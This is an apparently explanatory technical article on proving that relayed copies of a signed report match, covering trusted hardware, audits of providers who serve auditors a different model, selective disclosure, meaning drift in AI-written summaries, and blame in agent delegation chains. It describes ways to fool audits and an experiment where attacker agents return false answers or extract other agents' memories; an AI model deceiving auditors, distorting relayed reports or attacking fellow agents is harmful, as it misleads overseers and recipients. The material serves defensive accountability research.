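A hardware counter needs protection against power cuts. A TrInc device saves each attestation before it raises the counter, so the attestation isn't lost if the power fails. A well-timed cut between the two steps could leave an attestation for counter value 17 in memory with the counter still at 16. When the device restarts, it deletes any saved attestation with a value above the counter before accepting new requests.

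A dishonest hardware manufacturer could certify two devices with the same identity, or keep a copy of the key and sign whatever it wanted. Bicakci also notes that a well-resourced state might exploit undisclosed flaws in the processor's built-in software, and suggests using hardware from several manufacturers for important decisions. Recipients of report 17 could require attestations from two devices by different makers. An attacker would then have to defeat both, but the source could not issue reports if either device failed.

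### When auditors get a different model from users

A provider can mislead auditors without issuing two versions of anything. It could answer an auditor's test questions with a careful model and serve its users a cheaper one. The auditor's report would be authentic and identical for every recipient but describe a model that users never get. No two signed statements would conflict, because the auditor and the users asked different questions. To detect the switch, the auditor and users need evidence of which model produced each answer.

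Attested execution can supply it if users and auditors check their answers against the same measurement. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, offer a mathematical proof that does not rely on trusted hardware. The provider first registers a model by publishing commitments to its weights, which are short values that prevent it from changing the weights later. For each answer, the protocol then works as follows:

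1. The provider divides the model's computation into chunks and commits to the values that pass between them.
2. After the provider has done so, the verifier picks some of the chunks at random.
3. The provider proves that it computed those chunks correctly with the registered weights. It must always prove the chunks that connect to the question and the answer as well.

In a run of Llama-2-70B, the computation had 163 chunks. The provider proved five of them, including three that the protocol had picked at random. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to verify, and the verifier did not need the model's weights.

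If *b* of the *M* chunks open to random selection are false and the verifier picks *s* of them, the chance of missing all the false ones is

C(*M* − *b*, *s*) / C(*M*, *s*),

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* chunks out of *M*. With one false chunk among 161 and three picks, the chance of detection is only 3/161, or 1.9%. It would take 160 independent audits of the same falsification to reach 95%. A provider that simply ran another model would do much worse, because the chunks it must always prove would not match the registered weights. The low figure applies to a provider that can confine the falsification to one chunk, and Lim and Yong do not claim that every false answer can be produced that way.

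The guarantee depends on several conditions outside the proof. Users and auditors need a trustworthy registry that links the model's name to its commitments. The random choice must come from outside the provider, because a provider that could predict it could keep changing its false values until the selection missed them. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2. The prototype also uses test parameters, and whoever generated them might know their secret values and use those to forge proofs. The proof covers a version of the model that uses simplified arithmetic, so a valid proof does not establish that the ordinary model gave the user's answer. In a test, the two versions chose the same next word or word fragment about 85% of the time.

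In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) make it harder for a provider to hide selective answers, without proving which model ran. The provider answers a large set of questions and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves only some of them, using a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which ones it chose. The auditor includes a few questions whose answers it already knows, for example from asking them earlier through the public service, so a false answer to any of these exposes the provider.

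Godinot and colleagues apply this to models that make yes-or-no decisions and should say yes equally often to two groups of people. Suppose an ordinary audit has 400 questions, split evenly between the groups, and the gap between the groups is one percentage point above the limit. The provider can hide the excess by changing two answers. If the auditor instead secretly draws its 400 questions from a pool of 2,000, changing 220 answers is enough to pass with 95% probability, according to their formula. If the auditor already knows five of the correct answers, and the provider has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one, using the larger pool raises the chance of catching the provider from 2% to 37%.

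Those 220 changes are enough for the provider, but the theorem does not show that it needs so many. Most of them are a safety margin against an unlucky selection of questions. A provider willing to accept at best an even chance of passing could change about ten answers out of 2,000, the same proportion as two out of 400, and the auditor would again have only a 2% chance of catching it. The method is therefore most useful against providers that cannot risk failing an audit. It would be harder to apply to written reports, because two honest answers from a language model can differ in wording.

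## When relays redact, summarise or translate the report

Trusted hardware, logs and comparisons among recipients all deal with exact copies, but relays often have good reasons to pass on different texts. Suppose the regulator gets all of report 17, the insurer gets a copy without patients' names, and the hospital gets a short summary. The three texts have different hashes even if everyone is honest.

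"The same report" therefore needs a looser definition. Two redacted copies can count as the same if they come from one signed original and agree wherever they overlap. A summary or translation must also come from that original, but it has to preserve the meaning too, which a hash cannot check.

### Redacting a signed report

If the source signs a single hash of the whole text, the second auditor can't remove a line without invalidating the signature. To allow redaction, the source splits the report into parts and hashes each part separately.

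| Part | Content | Regulator | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issuer, report number, version and month | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| 2 | Number of failures | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| 3 | Names of the patients affected | Disclosed | Hidden |
| 4 | Cause of each failure | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| 5 | Changes to the system since then | Disclosed | Disclosed |

1. For each part, the source picks a random value, called a salt, and computes cᵢ = *H*(0 ‖ saltᵢ ‖ partᵢ).
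2. It combines the five hashes in a Merkle tree, as a log does with its entries:

   h₁₂ = *H*(1 ‖ c₁ ‖ c₂) and h₃₄ = *H*(1 ‖ c₃ ‖ c₄)
   h₁₂₃₄ = *H*(1 ‖ h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)
   root = *H*(1 ‖ h₁₂₃₄ ‖ c₅)

3. It signs the root together with the issuer, report number, version and number of parts, and registers this signed statement in a log.
4. The second auditor receives all the parts and salts. It sends the insurer parts 1, 2, 4 and 5 with their salts, and only the hash c₃ in place of part 3.
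5. The insurer hashes the four parts it received, combines the results with c₃ and checks that it gets the signed root.

As with a log entry, changing any disclosed part gives the wrong root. The regulator and the insurer can compare their copies by reading each other the root over the phone. If the roots match, all five parts are the same, including the one the insurer has never seen. If a court later orders the auditor to disclose part 3, the insurer can check it against c₃. The source must use the same salts for everyone, because new salts would give identical reports different roots.

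*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) is an internet standard for a similar method. It is mainly for identity data, where a person might disclose an address to one company and a birth date to another. The issuer signs a list of salted hashes instead of a tree, which works just as well for five parts. Fett and colleagues recommend a collision-resistant hash function but don't consider it essential for the uses they expect. It is essential for detecting equivocation, because a source that could find two versions of part 2 with the same hash could show one to the regulator and the other to the insurer under a single root.

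Relays can also use redacted copies to equivocate. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (Abu Ishgair, Okafor and colleagues, 2025) deals with software component inventories, which vendors often want to keep partly secret. It lists as a threat a split view in which customers get inconsistent redacted copies of the same inventory. The system it describes, Petra, encrypts the secret entries and builds a Merkle tree over the inventory, so a reader can check that a redacted entry matches its plain version. The prototype adds less than a kilobyte to each inventory exchanged. Petra doesn't try to establish that an inventory is complete, which would require checking it against other sources of data, and a Merkle tree over report 17 wouldn't show that the report is complete either.

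### Why every part needs its own salt

If part 3 contains only three names in alphabetical order and the hospital has 5,000 patients, there are about 21 billion possible groups of three. Without a salt, an insurer with the patient list could hash each group until one matched c₃, and a modern graphics card could finish the search in under a minute. The number of failures would be far easier to guess.

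With a salt, the insurer would have to guess the random value as well. Fett and colleagues recommend at least 128 random bits, which are too many to guess. If all five parts shared one salt, the insurer would learn it from the parts it is allowed to read and could then guess part 3 as before.

The source could save storage by deriving the salts from one master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the encryption keys in their Flight Recorder this way. An auditor who investigates three records out of a thousand gets three keys and cannot work out the others. But anyone who obtains the master key for a batch, for example through a subpoena, can open every record in that batch.

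### Why hidden parts must stay visible as gaps

The hash c₃ shows the insurer that part 3 exists, so the insurer can ask why the auditor hid it. If the auditor also hid part 4, it could send the single hash h₃₄ in place of both, which would not show how many parts were hidden. The source therefore also signs the number of parts.

Software can still remove the gaps after checking them. Under Fett and colleagues' standard, the recipient's software deletes any list item that the sender did not disclose. In one of their examples, a signed list of three nationalities becomes a list of two. If report 17 listed its three failures this way, an auditor could withhold all of them, and the insurer's software would show an empty list with a valid signature, which a reader could easily take to mean that there were no failures.

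The signed record still contains a placeholder for each hidden item, but the standard lets issuers add dummy placeholders to conceal the true number, so recipients can't reliably count hidden items this way. A separate failure count that relays cannot hide would solve the problem. The standard already forbids issuers from making hideable any field that recipients need to judge whether a record is valid, such as the issuer and expiry date. For reports, the number, version and month belong in the same category.

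Kodathala's audit log for AI agents keeps redactions visible. When an entry passes its retention date, the system erases its encrypted content but keeps the entry, marks it as redacted and logs the redaction. The hash chain remains valid because it covers hashes of the content, which the system retains.

Some cryptographers want redactions to be hard to detect. *Redactable Signature with Compactness from Set-Commitment* (2022) describes a property called "transparency", where people can't easily tell a redacted document's signature from an original one. This may suit a government office that wants to protect privacy, but the insurer couldn't tell that anything was missing.

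### How a relay can mislead by choosing parts

Suppose part 3 also records that one of the patients died. The auditor hides that part to protect the patients' names, and the insurer reads only about three failures, their causes and the repairs. The insurer may conclude that the failures were minor, although every part it received is genuine and the root matches. *Structured documents* (2012) argues more generally that a malicious party passing on a document can lead an honest reader to believe something false, even when different sections carry digital signatures.

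One defence is to restrict which parts of a report a relay may separate. *A Hierarchical Extraction Policy for Content Extraction Signatures* (Bull, Squire and Zheng, 2022) proposes grouping the parts of a signed document by section and subsection. Under such a rule, the source could require relays to disclose the number of failures and their severity together or not at all.

However, the source decides where the parts begin and end, so it can hide a death by putting it in the same part as the patients' names, so that it is redacted with them. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing a template with a separate part for severity.

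Recipients can also ask the relay to sign its selection. The selective-disclosure standard has an option for this, though it is meant to prove that the person presenting a record is its rightful holder. The holder signs a hash of the record and the disclosed parts, and names the intended reader. If the second auditor did this, the insurer would have evidence of which parts the auditor chose to send.

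### Why the original signature does not cover a summary

Suppose the deployer sends the hospital a one-line summary: "The system made three errors in May, all of which are now fixed." That sentence is not one of the five parts, so no salt or hash connects it to the signed root. The same is true of a translation, even a perfect one. The deployer can sign its own text, but the signature only identifies who issued it.

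The simplest remedy is to attach the signed original, so that anyone who can read both texts can compare them. This doesn't help if the original is confidential or the reader needs a translation.

The deployer could instead include the original's root in the signed summary. The hospital could then ask the regulator whether it has the same root, without seeing the full report. A match would show that the deployer named the right original, but the summary could still misrepresent it.

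Formats for such links already exist. C2PA, a set of specifications for recording the history of digital content, defines a record cryptographically bound to an image, recording or document. The SCITT architecture lets several issuers register statements under one subject, and Birkholz and colleagues allow the contents to be encrypted. If every relay registered its summary or translation under report 17, a monitor could find all the registered versions, but it would have to read them to check whether they agreed.

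### What quantised models show about unsigned transformations

AI models have the same problem. Developers sign the files that contain a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but many people run a quantised copy, with the weights rounded to save space. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the developer's signature does not cover this copy. The person who made the copy could sign it, but a dishonest person could sign a tampered copy just as easily. To confirm that the copy came from the signed weights, someone has to repeat the quantisation and get the same bytes.

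Liu and Tsai were able to assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised copies. None recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings that produced the copy, so none met their standard for repeating the process from recorded inputs. Of these collections, 148 lacked only this information.

They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the collections. Using only the published information, they reproduced one. Next, they supplied two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding, and the exact precision used for each block of weights. With these, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor, and five matched on another type.

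Some copies also depend on calibration data, a file of statistics about which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai tried to recompute one such file from the same text. None of the 186 entries matched the original exactly, though they typically differed by about 0.005%. Using the recomputed file changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the finished copy. They conclude that publishers must supply the original calibration file and its hash.

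Their remedy is a manifest, a signed list of everything that went into the copy. Independent testers can repeat the process and publish the results in a log, so users don't have to do so themselves. A relay could provide the same kind of manifest for a summary.

| Input | Quantised model | Summary of report 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hash of the full weights | Root of the signed report |
| Instructions | Precision for each block of weights | Prompt, target language and length |
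| Additional material | Calibration data | Glossary or earlier reports |
| Tool and environment | Program version, compiler, processor and settings | Model version, random seed, software and processor |

The relay would also sign the hash of the finished summary. Bicakci similarly links an application, model, prompt and output, but relies on attested hardware instead of asking others to repeat the run.

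A successful repetition confirms that the relay used the process it declared, but that process may itself be misleading. If the prompt asks the model to mention only failures that caused a death, anyone who repeats the run will get the same misleading summary. Liu and Tsai similarly acknowledge that repeating an honest quantisation of maliciously prepared weights reproduces the malicious model. A manifest at least lets readers see and criticise the prompt.

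The hospital can't repeat the run if the original is confidential. The regulator has the full text, so it could repeat the run and publish whether the summary matched.

### Why repeating a summary can give different words

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random. The relay can make the random choices repeatable by recording the seed, or avoid them by always taking the most likely word, but with either method the text may still differ on the next run.

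This is partly because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two words are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects every word after it.

Willison (2025) quotes work from Thinking Machines Lab that traces most of this variation to changes in server load. Servers process requests from several users together, in batches whose size depends on traffic. The software may divide the calculations differently depending on the batch size, so other people's requests can change the wording of the hospital's summary.

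Newer software avoids this by calculating each request the same way whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs with ordinary software. With the new method, all the outputs matched, but it added about 34% overhead.

This makes manifests practical for a relay that runs a downloadable model on its own machines. The regulator would need the same model and software, and probably the same type of processor, given the differences Liu and Tsai found. If the relay uses a commercial service, the regulator depends on the provider to offer repeatable output and keep the old model available.

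As with attested runs, the deployer could try hundreds of seeds and publish the mildest summary, and anyone who repeated that run would get a match. A contract could fix the prompt and require the seed to be derived from the report's root. But a source that colluded with the deployer could try different salts until the root produced a convenient seed. It would be safer to base the seed on a random number that somebody else publishes after the report is in the log.

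### How much rewriting changes a report

An honest relay that uses a language model may still change a report's meaning. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into other languages and back up to 100 times. They then split each result into separate claims and had another model check how many the original text supported. Translation through Thai caused much more loss than translation through French, which caused little. When two models shared the translation and each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the original supported only about 5% of the claims after ten rounds.

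By the tenth round of one translation chain through Thai, an article about a lorry driver's fine had become a story about a bus being fined. By the hundredth, it was about a small car receiving compensation. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so these results overstate the risk from a single translation by a leading model. Stricter prompts and less randomness reduced the distortion. With almost no randomness, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

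Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes still accumulate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. Each model made an edit and then had to reverse it, for example by splitting a set of accounts into categories and merging them again. A perfect model would return the original document.

| Model | Score after one edit and its reversal | Score after ten such pairs |
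|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

The results after one pair are more relevant to report 17, which might go through one or two relays, and newer models may do better. But Laban and colleagues found that the errors were few and severe, so a summary could be almost entirely correct and still give the wrong number of failures.

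Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One rewrite turned a possible explanation for a radiology finding into a definite one. The models changed the level of certainty in 24% to 38% of radiology paraphrases, and in up to 75% of scientific findings rewritten as news. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Claude 4.5 Haiku raised it in 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and in 40% after five.

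If report 17 says the system "may have caused" a wrong dose, the insurer's version could say that it did. Telling the models to preserve certainty made them raise it about as often as they lowered it, but they still changed it in around 40% of the scientific sentences they rewrote. The effect was smaller in complete radiology reports, at 2% to 5% of the sentences compared, although Belem and colleagues have not fully validated that measurement.

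Making a summary repeatable can worsen this problem. When Belem and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely word, changes in certainty became more common, and most of the additional changes were increases. A relay that needs repeatable output might do better to keep some randomness and record the seed.

Readers are unlikely to notice from the wording alone that relaying has damaged a report. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) found that people judged text more polished and credible after AI systems had passed it along a chain, even though it contained less accurate information and fewer points of view.

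### Comparing the meaning of two versions

The hospital and the insurer could use a language model to check whether their versions agree. Available tests suggest it would be useful for finding possible conflicts but too unreliable to settle them.

Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini judge which of two texts expressed more certainty, and compared its answers with those of 129 people. The model's answers correlated more strongly with the group's average view than a typical individual's did (0.47 compared with 0.34). But the people agreed only weakly with each other, so there was often no clear right answer.

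General similarity measures also miss details that matter. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each of their 52 fields and tested general measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, against these programs. The general measures accounted for at most 25% of the variation in the specialised scores. Alimoğlu's similarity threshold also accepted most fabricated answers.

Any check that tolerates harmless differences gives an attacker room to make harmful ones. Liu and Tsai tested this with quantised models, using statistics designed to tolerate ordinary rounding differences while catching tampering. They made small changes to the weights for a single word, which made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the statistics detected the changes. Someone who knows how a model compares summaries could similarly look for a misleading wording that it accepts.

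A conflict between two summaries is much weaker evidence of equivocation than a conflict between two signed originals. Honest relays can summarise the same report differently, and two summaries can agree because both omit the same failure. Someone who is allowed to read the original should therefore compare each version with it.

Laban and colleagues wrote scoring programs that suggest a more reliable approach. Their recipe program extracts the ingredients and quantities before comparing them, so it treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as equal but penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g. A program for incident reports could extract the month, number of failures and severity, and compare those exactly.

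No one has to compare meanings for the most important facts if the deployer attaches parts 1 and 2 of the signed report to its summary, with their salts and the hashes needed to compute the root. The hospital can then check the number of failures itself, but it still has to rely on the deployer's wording for their causes and for how certain the source was about those causes.

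## Working out who is to blame

Once the regulator and the hospital discover that their copies of report 17 conflict, they will want to know who caused the discrepancy. What they can prove depends mainly on who signed what.

### What a mismatch proves

If both copies carry the source's valid signature and the label "report 17 version 1", either the source or somebody else with its key signed both. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for connecting AI agents, makes it harder for a signer to blame a stolen key. Only the kernel, a protected layer of software, holds the key and signs for the agent. An agent can then disown a valid signature only by claiming that somebody compromised the kernel, and investigators can check this claim against records of how the kernel protected the key. This helps less with report 17, because the operator is part of the source and may run the kernel itself.

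A source could also wait until somebody exposes it and then claim that its key was stolen. Sello, the receipt system that Figuera designed for AI agents' actions, limits this by keeping a signer's earlier signatures valid after it cancels a key, as long as a log recorded them before the cancellation took effect. The rule relies on the log's clock because a signer can backdate its own statements. If a log recorded both versions of report 17 in May, the source could not disown either by cancelling its key in June, unless the key registry accepted a backdated cancellation. However, an honest source remains responsible for whatever a thief signed before the source noticed the theft.

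A copy with a failed signature proves much less. Suppose the regulator presents a copy that reads "no failures", and the source's signature does not match the text. The first auditor may have changed it, but the regulator may also have received a genuine copy, changed it and blamed the auditor. Anyone with a text editor could produce the same file, so it does not prove who changed the text.

Silence leaves no signed evidence. If the regulator says that it never received version 2, the source may not have sent it, the auditor may have held it back, or the regulator may be lying. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), a system for holding networked computers accountable, has separate verdicts for proof and silence. A computer is "exposed" if another holds proof that it misbehaved. It is "suspected" if it has not acknowledged a message, and can clear itself by doing so. A computer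 that ignores messages but never sends a wrong one can never be exposed, because a slow connection would look the same. *LØ* (2023), a system that detects when blockchain nodes manipulate transactions, makes the same distinction and requires that no honest node remain under suspicion forever.

### Evidence that cannot frame an honest party

Evidence is non-frameable if dishonest parties cannot produce it against someone who followed the rules. Kucherenko and colleagues prove this for the evidence that Fortress users can publish against a server, even if an attacker controls every user. A valid accusation must include the server's signatures, which the attacker cannot forge, so the attacker can use only messages that the honest server sent.

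Evidence is non-frameable if no one can fabricate it against an honest source. Without this property, an auditor who altered a report could fabricate evidence against the source, and a guilty source could dismiss genuine evidence as a possible fabrication. Two different texts signed by the source with the same report number and version are non-frameable evidence as long as an honest source never signs such a pair.

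Testimony does not meet this standard. If the hospital, the insurer and the deployer all say that the first auditor changed the report, their word is convincing only if at least one of them is telling the truth. *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* (2021), which concerns blockchains, excludes such verdicts. Users may assume some nodes are honest when deciding which record to accept, but a finding that a node broke the rules must not depend on any such assumption.

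Whether others can repeat the judgement also matters. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) points out that nobody has to trust a judge who works offline from public information, because anyone can redo the judgement. A court could redo a judgement based on two signed texts and the source's public key, but not one based on the regulator's recollection of what arrived.

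### How the Verified Execution Trace works

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, by Laws, Lazou and colleagues (November 2026), applies these ideas to AI agents that pass a task along a chain. Each agent does the part it can and delegates the rest. Their protocol, the Verified Execution Trace, records who did what:

1. A user gives the task a unique identifier, lists the agents allowed to work on it, sets a deadline, and signs and sends this first message.
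2. Each agent adds a signed message with its result and the remaining work, then sends the whole series of messages, called the trace, to the next agent.
3. The next agent checks the trace before it accepts the task.
4. The last agent sends the result and the complete trace to the user, who can forward the trace to an investigator. (Laws and colleagues call this party the auditor, but unlike the auditors in the running example it relays nothing.)

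Every message has ten fields, which would carry over to report 17 roughly as follows.

| Fields in each message | Equivalent for report 17 |
|---|---|
| Task identifier | Issuer, report number and version |
| Step number | Position in the chain of relays |
| Time and deadline | Time of forwarding and last date for delivery |
| Sender and receiver | For example, the first auditor and the regulator |
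| Result and remaining work | Text of the report, with no work remaining |
| Allowed agents | List of permitted relays and recipients |
| Hash of the previous message | Link to the message that the relay received |

The messages form a hash chain, which agents can check in two ways. With sender verification, an agent checks the user's original message and the signature of the agent directly before it. With full-trace verification, it checks every signature and every link. Laws and colleagues recommend the full check because signatures take almost no time compared with running a language model. A report that passes through several relays also needs the full check, since any relay may have changed the text.

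The receiving agent also checks that the sender and receiver are on the list, that nobody has changed the deadline, and that the step number is right. Finally, it looks up the task and step in its own records and refuses to carry out the same step twice.

### When one agent signs two messages for the same step

By the theorem on equivocation, if an investigator holds two different, validly signed messages with the same task identifier, step number and sender, the sender is malicious, except with negligible probability. The proof relies on each agent's record of the steps it has accepted. An honest agent accepts each step only once, so it signs only one message for it. An agent that lost its records could break this rule by accident, so the two messages are stronger evidence that the sender broke the rule than that it was malicious.

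The investigator still has to find both messages. If a dishonest agent sends them to two different agents, it can let one branch of the task end without returning a result, so the user never receives both results. The investigator can therefore ask every agent on the list for every trace it saw for that task. Honest agents comply, so the investigator finds any branch that reached one of them, although this does not prevent the fork.

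For report 17, an investigator could ask all the relays and recipients for their copies if it had a list of them. In Haeberlen and colleagues' system, each computer has assigned witnesses, and everyone who receives a signed statement from that computer routinely forwards it to those witnesses. If each recipient of a report forwarded its signed copy to witnesses assigned to the source, the witnesses could find the conflict before anyone had a reason to complain.

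The theorem cannot be applied to reports as written, because each signed message names its receiver. Copies of report 17 sent to three relays would be three different messages even if their text were identical, and an honest source would look guilty. The source should therefore sign the report separately from the delivery message, and investigators should apply the rule only to the report. A version of the protocol by Laws and colleagues handles tasks that branch, but it replaces step numbers with references to earlier messages, so the theorem does not apply to it unchanged. The report's number and version would have to replace the step number.

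### Blaming the link between two parties

Suppose the regulator rejects a message from the first auditor because a signature fails. The investigator did not see what travelled between them, so it cannot tell whether the auditor sent a bad message or the regulator damaged a good one. Laws and colleagues therefore have the investigator blame the link and name both parties. At least one of them must be dishonest, because if both were honest, the auditor would have sent a valid message, it would have arrived unchanged, and the regulator would have accepted it.

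Repeated disputes can narrow down who is to blame. If the first auditor has ten clients and a dispute with each, it appears in all ten disputes and each client in only one. Laws and colleagues suggest a reputation scheme based on this pattern. However, Haeberlen and colleagues point out that reputation systems typically catch only repeat offenders and that a group of dishonest parties can denounce an honest one. A monthly report would also build up a record slowly.

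A better solution for report 17 would be for each relay to sign the complete file it forwards, including the source's signature. If the regulator then holds a file on which the auditor's signature is valid but the source's is not, only the auditor or someone with its key could have signed it. It makes no difference whether the auditor changed the text or passed on a bad copy, because an honest auditor would have rejected the bad copy. Recipients would have to refuse files without a valid relay signature, so sending an unsigned file would be equivalent to sending nothing.

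### Blame for a dropped task

If a task misses its deadline, the investigator asks each agent for the longest trace it saw, takes the longest valid one, and blames the link between the last sender and the intended receiver. Here too, at least one of the two must be dishonest. An honest sender delegates only if the receiver has time to respond, and an honest receiver would have sent a further message before the deadline. If both were honest, either the trace would be longer or the user would have the result.

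Suppose the source sends version 2 of report 17 to the first auditor, who does nothing. The longest trace ends with the source's message, so the investigator names the source and the auditor. If the auditor instead signs a message to the regulator but doesn't send it, the longest trace ends one step later, and the investigator names the auditor and the regulator. The auditor is named either way, but it can choose which innocent party is named with it.

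### What the protocol assumes

The proofs assume secure signatures and hashes, and public keys that everyone can link to the right party. Laws and colleagues also assume that the investigator is trustworthy, that users are honest, that malicious agents do not collude, and that messages between honest agents arrive unchanged within a known time.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for report 17. If the hospital ordered the report, it would be the user, and the protocol relies on the user being honest. An investigator would have to treat the hospital like any other party, because it might lie about its copy to shift responsibility for a wrong prescription. Collusion between the source and an auditor is also one of the four possible causes of the mismatch. Two different texts signed by the source would still prove that the source was at fault, but a colluding auditor could refuse to hand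 over the second text.

### What the 98% result measures

Laws and colleagues tested 13 types of attack on AgentNet, an existing system of delegating agents. They used two models, the proprietary gpt-6.1-sol and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B-FP8. The tasks came from HiddenBench, which splits the facts needed for each task among the agents so that none can solve it alone. Each team had four agents, including one randomly chosen attacker, and worked on 20 tasks with five trials per task.

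The attacks worked well without the protocol. With gpt-6.1-sol, an attacker that received the task and returned a false answer always made the team fail. Another attack made the models process 7.7 times as much text.

The investigator then examined traces from the gpt-6.1-sol runs. On average across the 13 attack types, the parties it blamed included the attacker 98% of the time. Most of this result came from a language model, also gpt-6.1-sol, that read the traces and named a culprit.

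| Method of detection | Attack types | How often the blame included the attacker | Agents blamed each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and hash checks | 4 | 100% | 2 |
| Language-model judge | 9 | 97% | 1 |

The cryptographic checks identified attackers who changed the user's task or the record of completed work, but each time also flagged an innocent agent. Laws and colleagues count each such pair as 50% precision, which brings their reported average to 83%.

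The other nine attacks broke no cryptographic rule. An agent that signs a false answer has followed the protocol, so only someone who reads the answer can object. The judge's instructions stated that exactly one agent was an adversary and required the judge to name one even if none was obviously malicious. Given a trace in which every agent was honest, a judge that followed these instructions would accuse an innocent agent. The test included only traces from the attack experiments, so it did not measure the rate of false accusations.

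The judge's success also depended heavily on its instructions. On seven of the attack types, the judge identified the attacker 64% of the time with instructions adapted from an earlier benchmark on finding failures, and 96% of the time with the new ones. For attempts to extract another agent's stored memories, the new instructions raised the rate from 14% to 100%.

None of the 13 attacks involved an agent sending two versions of the same step or dropping a task, so the 98% figure provides no evidence about the rules most relevant to report 17, which rest on proofs. A judge would help in choosing whom to question first, but it could be misled into blaming an honest party. A conflict over report 17 might also have no culprit, for example if a correction was slow to arrive.

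### Receipts signed by the receiver

A receipt can settle a dispute over delivery if the receiver signs it. In Sello, the receiver is the online service that an AI agent calls, and its receipt contains the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and response. Figuera compares the service to a notary, who is present at an event but independent of the person whose conduct is in question. Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about half a millisecond of computing time.

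For report 17, the regulator would sign a receipt listing the report's number, version and hash, the relay's name and the time, and return it to the first auditor. If the regulator later denied receiving the report, the auditor could produce the receipt. The receipt would also protect the auditor if the regulator presented an altered copy, because that copy's hash would not match the one the regulator had signed.

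*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs an AI agent issues a receipt each time the agent uses a tool. This caught 91% of the false claims that Basu planted in test responses. But the software authenticates the receipts with message authentication codes, so an operator who held the key could forge them. The receipts can therefore catch a model that invents results, but they cannot settle a dispute between the operator and a regulator.

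Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, deal with disputes that arise long after the event. They combine a message's signature, log proofs and any receipt in a bundle that a reviewer can check offline. A receipt is the receiver's signed statement that it has accepted that particular message for processing. A successful transmission or a log entry does not count as a receipt, and even a receipt does not show that anybody read the message. The reviewer also needs dated records of which key belonged to whom. In a test with synthetic healthcare messages, their software rejected all 17 faulty or incomplete bundles under its strictest settings. They tested the receipts in a separate study.

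#### When the receiver refuses to sign

A dishonest regulator can read the report and never return a receipt. If the regulator has to send the receipt first, a dishonest auditor can collect it and withhold the report. A missing receipt therefore does not show whether the auditor failed to send the report or the regulator refused to sign. Figuera acknowledges that services have to choose to issue receipts, and that none had adopted Sello in 2026. An agent also leaves no receipts if it uses only services that do not issue them.

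In Haeberlen and colleagues' system, a sender that gets no acknowledgement can ask the receiver's witnesses to forward the message and request one. If the receiver still doesn't acknowledge the message, all the honest computers eventually suspect it and can stop dealing with it until it does. This works only if at least one witness is honest. The first auditor could similarly ask the insurer and the hospital to pass version 2 to the regulator. The regulator would then have the correction, whoever was responsible for the delay.

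Treitz explains that a certificate log operator's signed promise to add a certificate by a deadline is evidence against the operator if the certificate is still missing afterward. An auditor who receives version 2 could likewise sign a promise to post it in a named log within a day. If a monitor read the log after the deadline and did not find version 2, the signed promise and the log's contents would together show that the auditor had not kept the promise. The auditor could still object that the log's operator had refused the entry, so auditors should be allowed to use a second log.

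### Applying the rules to report 17

The table applies these rules to the four possible causes of the mismatch. Where two rows describe the same cause, the second shows what additional signatures would achieve. "The source" and "the first auditor" include anyone who stole their keys.

| Cause | Evidence | Party convicted | Doubt remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source issued two versions | Two texts with the source's valid signature, both labelled version 1 | The source | Whether it was deliberate, and which text is true |
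| A relay altered the report | A text with a failed source signature | Nobody | The first auditor or the regulator may have changed it |
| A relay altered the report | The same text inside a file that the first auditor signed | The first auditor | Whether it changed the text or forwarded a bad copy |
| A relay withheld the correction | The regulator has only version 1, and nobody has receipts | Nobody | The source, the first auditor, the regulator or the network may be responsible |
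| A relay withheld the correction | The first auditor's signed promise to post version 2, and a log without it after the deadline | The first auditor | Whether the log's operator refused the entry |
| The source and the first auditor colluded | Two source-signed texts labelled version 1, and the auditor's signed assurance that everyone received "no failures" | The source | Whether the auditor lied or was mistaken |

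In the fourth row, a receipt from the first auditor for version 2 would show that the source had sent the correction. The fault could then lie with the auditor, the regulator or the connection between them.

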